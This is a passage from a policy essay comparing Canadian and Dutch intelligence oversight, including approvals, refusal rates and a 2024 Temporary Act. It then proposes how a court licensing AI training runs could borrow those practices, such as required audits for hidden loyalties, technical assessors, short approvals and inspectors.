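The *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) shows that the commissioners reviewed 58 authorizations from 2021 to 2025. They approved 48 in full, eight in part and one with conditions. They rejected one, which covered the four dataset classes. In the only partial refusal of 2025, Noël approved eight classes of otherwise illegal acts that CSIS employees or informants may commit, but rejected a ninth. The minister had not explained how that class would respect the statute's absolute limits, such as the ban on causing bodily harm, or considered its effects on institutions such as universities and the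 press.

Noël has also used shorter approvals to obtain information. In 2024, CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years but left out details of a compliance problem, so he approved it for only one year. When CSIS applied for renewal in 2025, it addressed his concerns, and he approved the dataset again.

His main limitation is that the law does not entitle him to see Cabinet confidences, the secret papers from ministers' collective deliberations, even when a minister relied on them. Noël has objected that he cannot fully assess a decision without the documents behind it. Wark, in *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key*, sees no need for the small office to look for evidence beyond what decision-makers provide. What they provide may be enough to test whether a minister's reasons make sense, but relying on it leaves the commissioner as exposed to missing facts as the judges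 were in the Carter Page case.

### The Dutch committee and the law that followed

The Dutch TIB, whose full name means "review committee for the use of powers", handles far more cases. The civilian and military intelligence services need a minister's permission for intrusive methods such as hacking, and they may not begin until the committee finds that permission lawful. It applies five tests:

- the method is necessary
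- the harm is not out of proportion to the purpose
- no less intrusive method would work
- the operation is as targeted as possible
- the request meets the statute's formal requirements

A permission usually lasts three months, and the committee reviews every renewal. In 2025 it ruled on 4,615 requests, about 96 percent of them within a week of the minister's decision. It found 206 unlawful, or 4.5 percent. The services revised and resubmitted almost 70 percent of those, and the committee approved them. The remaining 60, or 1.3 percent of all requests, were never approved.

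In more than half of the 206 cases, the intrusion was out of proportion to its purpose, or the service had not shown that it was proportionate. The services often wanted to learn about someone they considered a threat by monitoring people or companies they did not consider a threat. The committee allows this in some circumstances, but not as often as the services would like. It also rejected some operations meant to prepare for bulk data collection.

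The TIB (2025) recalled in a letter to parliament that both services had complained that the 2017 law governing these reviews was an obstacle. A Temporary Act that took effect in July 2024 gave them more room to investigate countries that run offensive cyber programs against the Netherlands. It removed the TIB's binding advance review for several powers. A separate supervisory body, the CTIVD, can instead make binding decisions on some points during or after an operation.

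So far the services have used the act sparingly, relying on it for only 70 requests in 2025, or 1.5 percent. The act had a larger effect on cable interception, which mostly collects the communications of people who are not under investigation. When the services explore which cables might be useful, they no longer have to justify each customer's channel separately. In 2025 they explored more data streams, and more kinds of streams, than before. The committee still thinks cable interception yields too little useful intelligence for the amount of data the services collect.

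The act also lets ministers appeal the committee's decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. In the first such case, in May 2025, the council overturned a refusal because the committee had misunderstood the scope of the permission and how the military service would reduce the data. The appeal corrected a mistake, but the committee now has to write much longer decisions covering every legal point, which strains its staff of 17 and has delayed some operations. Ministers also have no reason to appeal an approval, so in practice appeals can only correct decisions that are too strict.

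One case suggests that even a binding veto is hard to use against an operation that is already running. A service asked to renew a years-old operation under the Temporary Act, and the committee expected to find the request unlawful. Because a refusal could have interrupted the operation during an appeal, the committee suggested that the service submit the renewal under the 2017 law. It approved that version immediately and rejected the other, and the operation continued. The approved version may well have met the legal tests, but the committee had helped the service avoid the consequences of a refusal, much as US judges have let faulty Section 702 programs continue while they were being fixed.

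The Dutch government plans to combine advance review, later supervision and complaint handling in one body, as part of a wider reform expected in 2028. Both existing bodies support the merger but want the new body to have binding powers throughout an operation.

### Why the refusal rates cannot be ranked

The selection effect alone makes it unreliable to rank the Dutch committee's 4.5 percent refusal rate against Canada's one complete refusal in 58 and the US surveillance court's three full denials among 257 draft applications in 2025. The bodies also count different things. One Canadian authorization can cover a broad category of an agency's work for a year, while a Dutch request typically covers three months of a particular operation. The totals also change if the parts of a request are counted separately. Canada recorded its 2025 decision on otherwise illegal acts as one partial approval,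 but the commissioner had rejected one of nine classes.

Frequent renewals can make a strict body look lenient. Suppose two countries each receive requests for 1,000 new operations, and each refuses 100. If approvals last a year, the first country's refusal rate is 10 percent. In the second, approvals last three months, so the 900 approved operations return three times within the year. If the body approves every renewal, the rate is

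100 ÷ (1,000 + 2,700) ≈ 2.7 percent

The two bodies have stopped exactly the same number of operations.

The figures also omit some refusals where a minister reviews applications first. If a British minister rejects a weak warrant application, no Judicial Commissioner sees it. In Sweden no minister screens applications, so the court would have to reject a similar one itself. The US figures include drafts the government dropped after a warning from the court, while the Dutch committee's 4.5 percent includes requests it approved after changes.

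Even changes in one country's rate need careful interpretation. The share of requests that the Dutch committee found unlawful rose from 3.6 percent in 2024 to 4.5 percent in 2025. Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten* puts the 2024 total at 159 requests. The committee considered just over a quarter of the civilian service's failures avoidable. These involved careless omissions, which it attributed partly to the service's decision to do less internal legal checking. Part of the rise may therefore reflect worse applications.

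### What a training law could borrow

The Canadian decisions suggest that a company applying to a training court should have to explain how it met each legal requirement rather than merely restate it. If a training law required a search for hidden loyalties, for example, the company would have to describe the search, including which data it covered and what it could miss.

The Dutch committee's technical member is also worth copying. In one 2025 case, the military service asked to hack a target but did not describe certain technical risks. The committee already knew about those risks from its own work and refused the request. A judge without technical help might not have noticed the omission. An Article III federal court could not let an engineer vote alongside its judges, but Congress could require the court's engineers to submit a written assessment and the judge to answer it. A tribunal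 outside Article III could have a voting engineer, but it would have weaker protection from the president.

Canada's treatment of the unapproved dataset suggests what to do with a partly trained model. If a company's authorization expired and the judge refused to renew it, the law could require the company to keep the model encrypted and unused while it prepared a better application, and to delete the model if it did not get approval within a fixed period. This rule would work only if the court had controlled the copies from the start, but it would remove much of the benefit of starting a run and hoping for approval later.

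A training court should also have its own inspectors, as the British commissioners do. Short approvals, like those used in Canada, would give the inspectors' findings more force. If inspectors found that a company could not account for copies of its model, the judge could authorize training only 30 days at a time until the company found them. Money should not be an obstacle, since the Dutch committee's 2025 budget was €2.15 million, less than the hypothetical company would lose by leaving its chips idle for one day.

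Sweden's privacy representative is harder to assess without figures, but a similar representative of the public could raise objections when the company and the agency agree. The law should require the court to publish how often the representative objected and how the judge responded.

Including Canada's exception for Cabinet papers in a training law would be a serious mistake. In a joint project between a company and the government, those papers might contain the only written account of what officials planned to do with the model. The court would need to read them before approving the run, even if the public could not.
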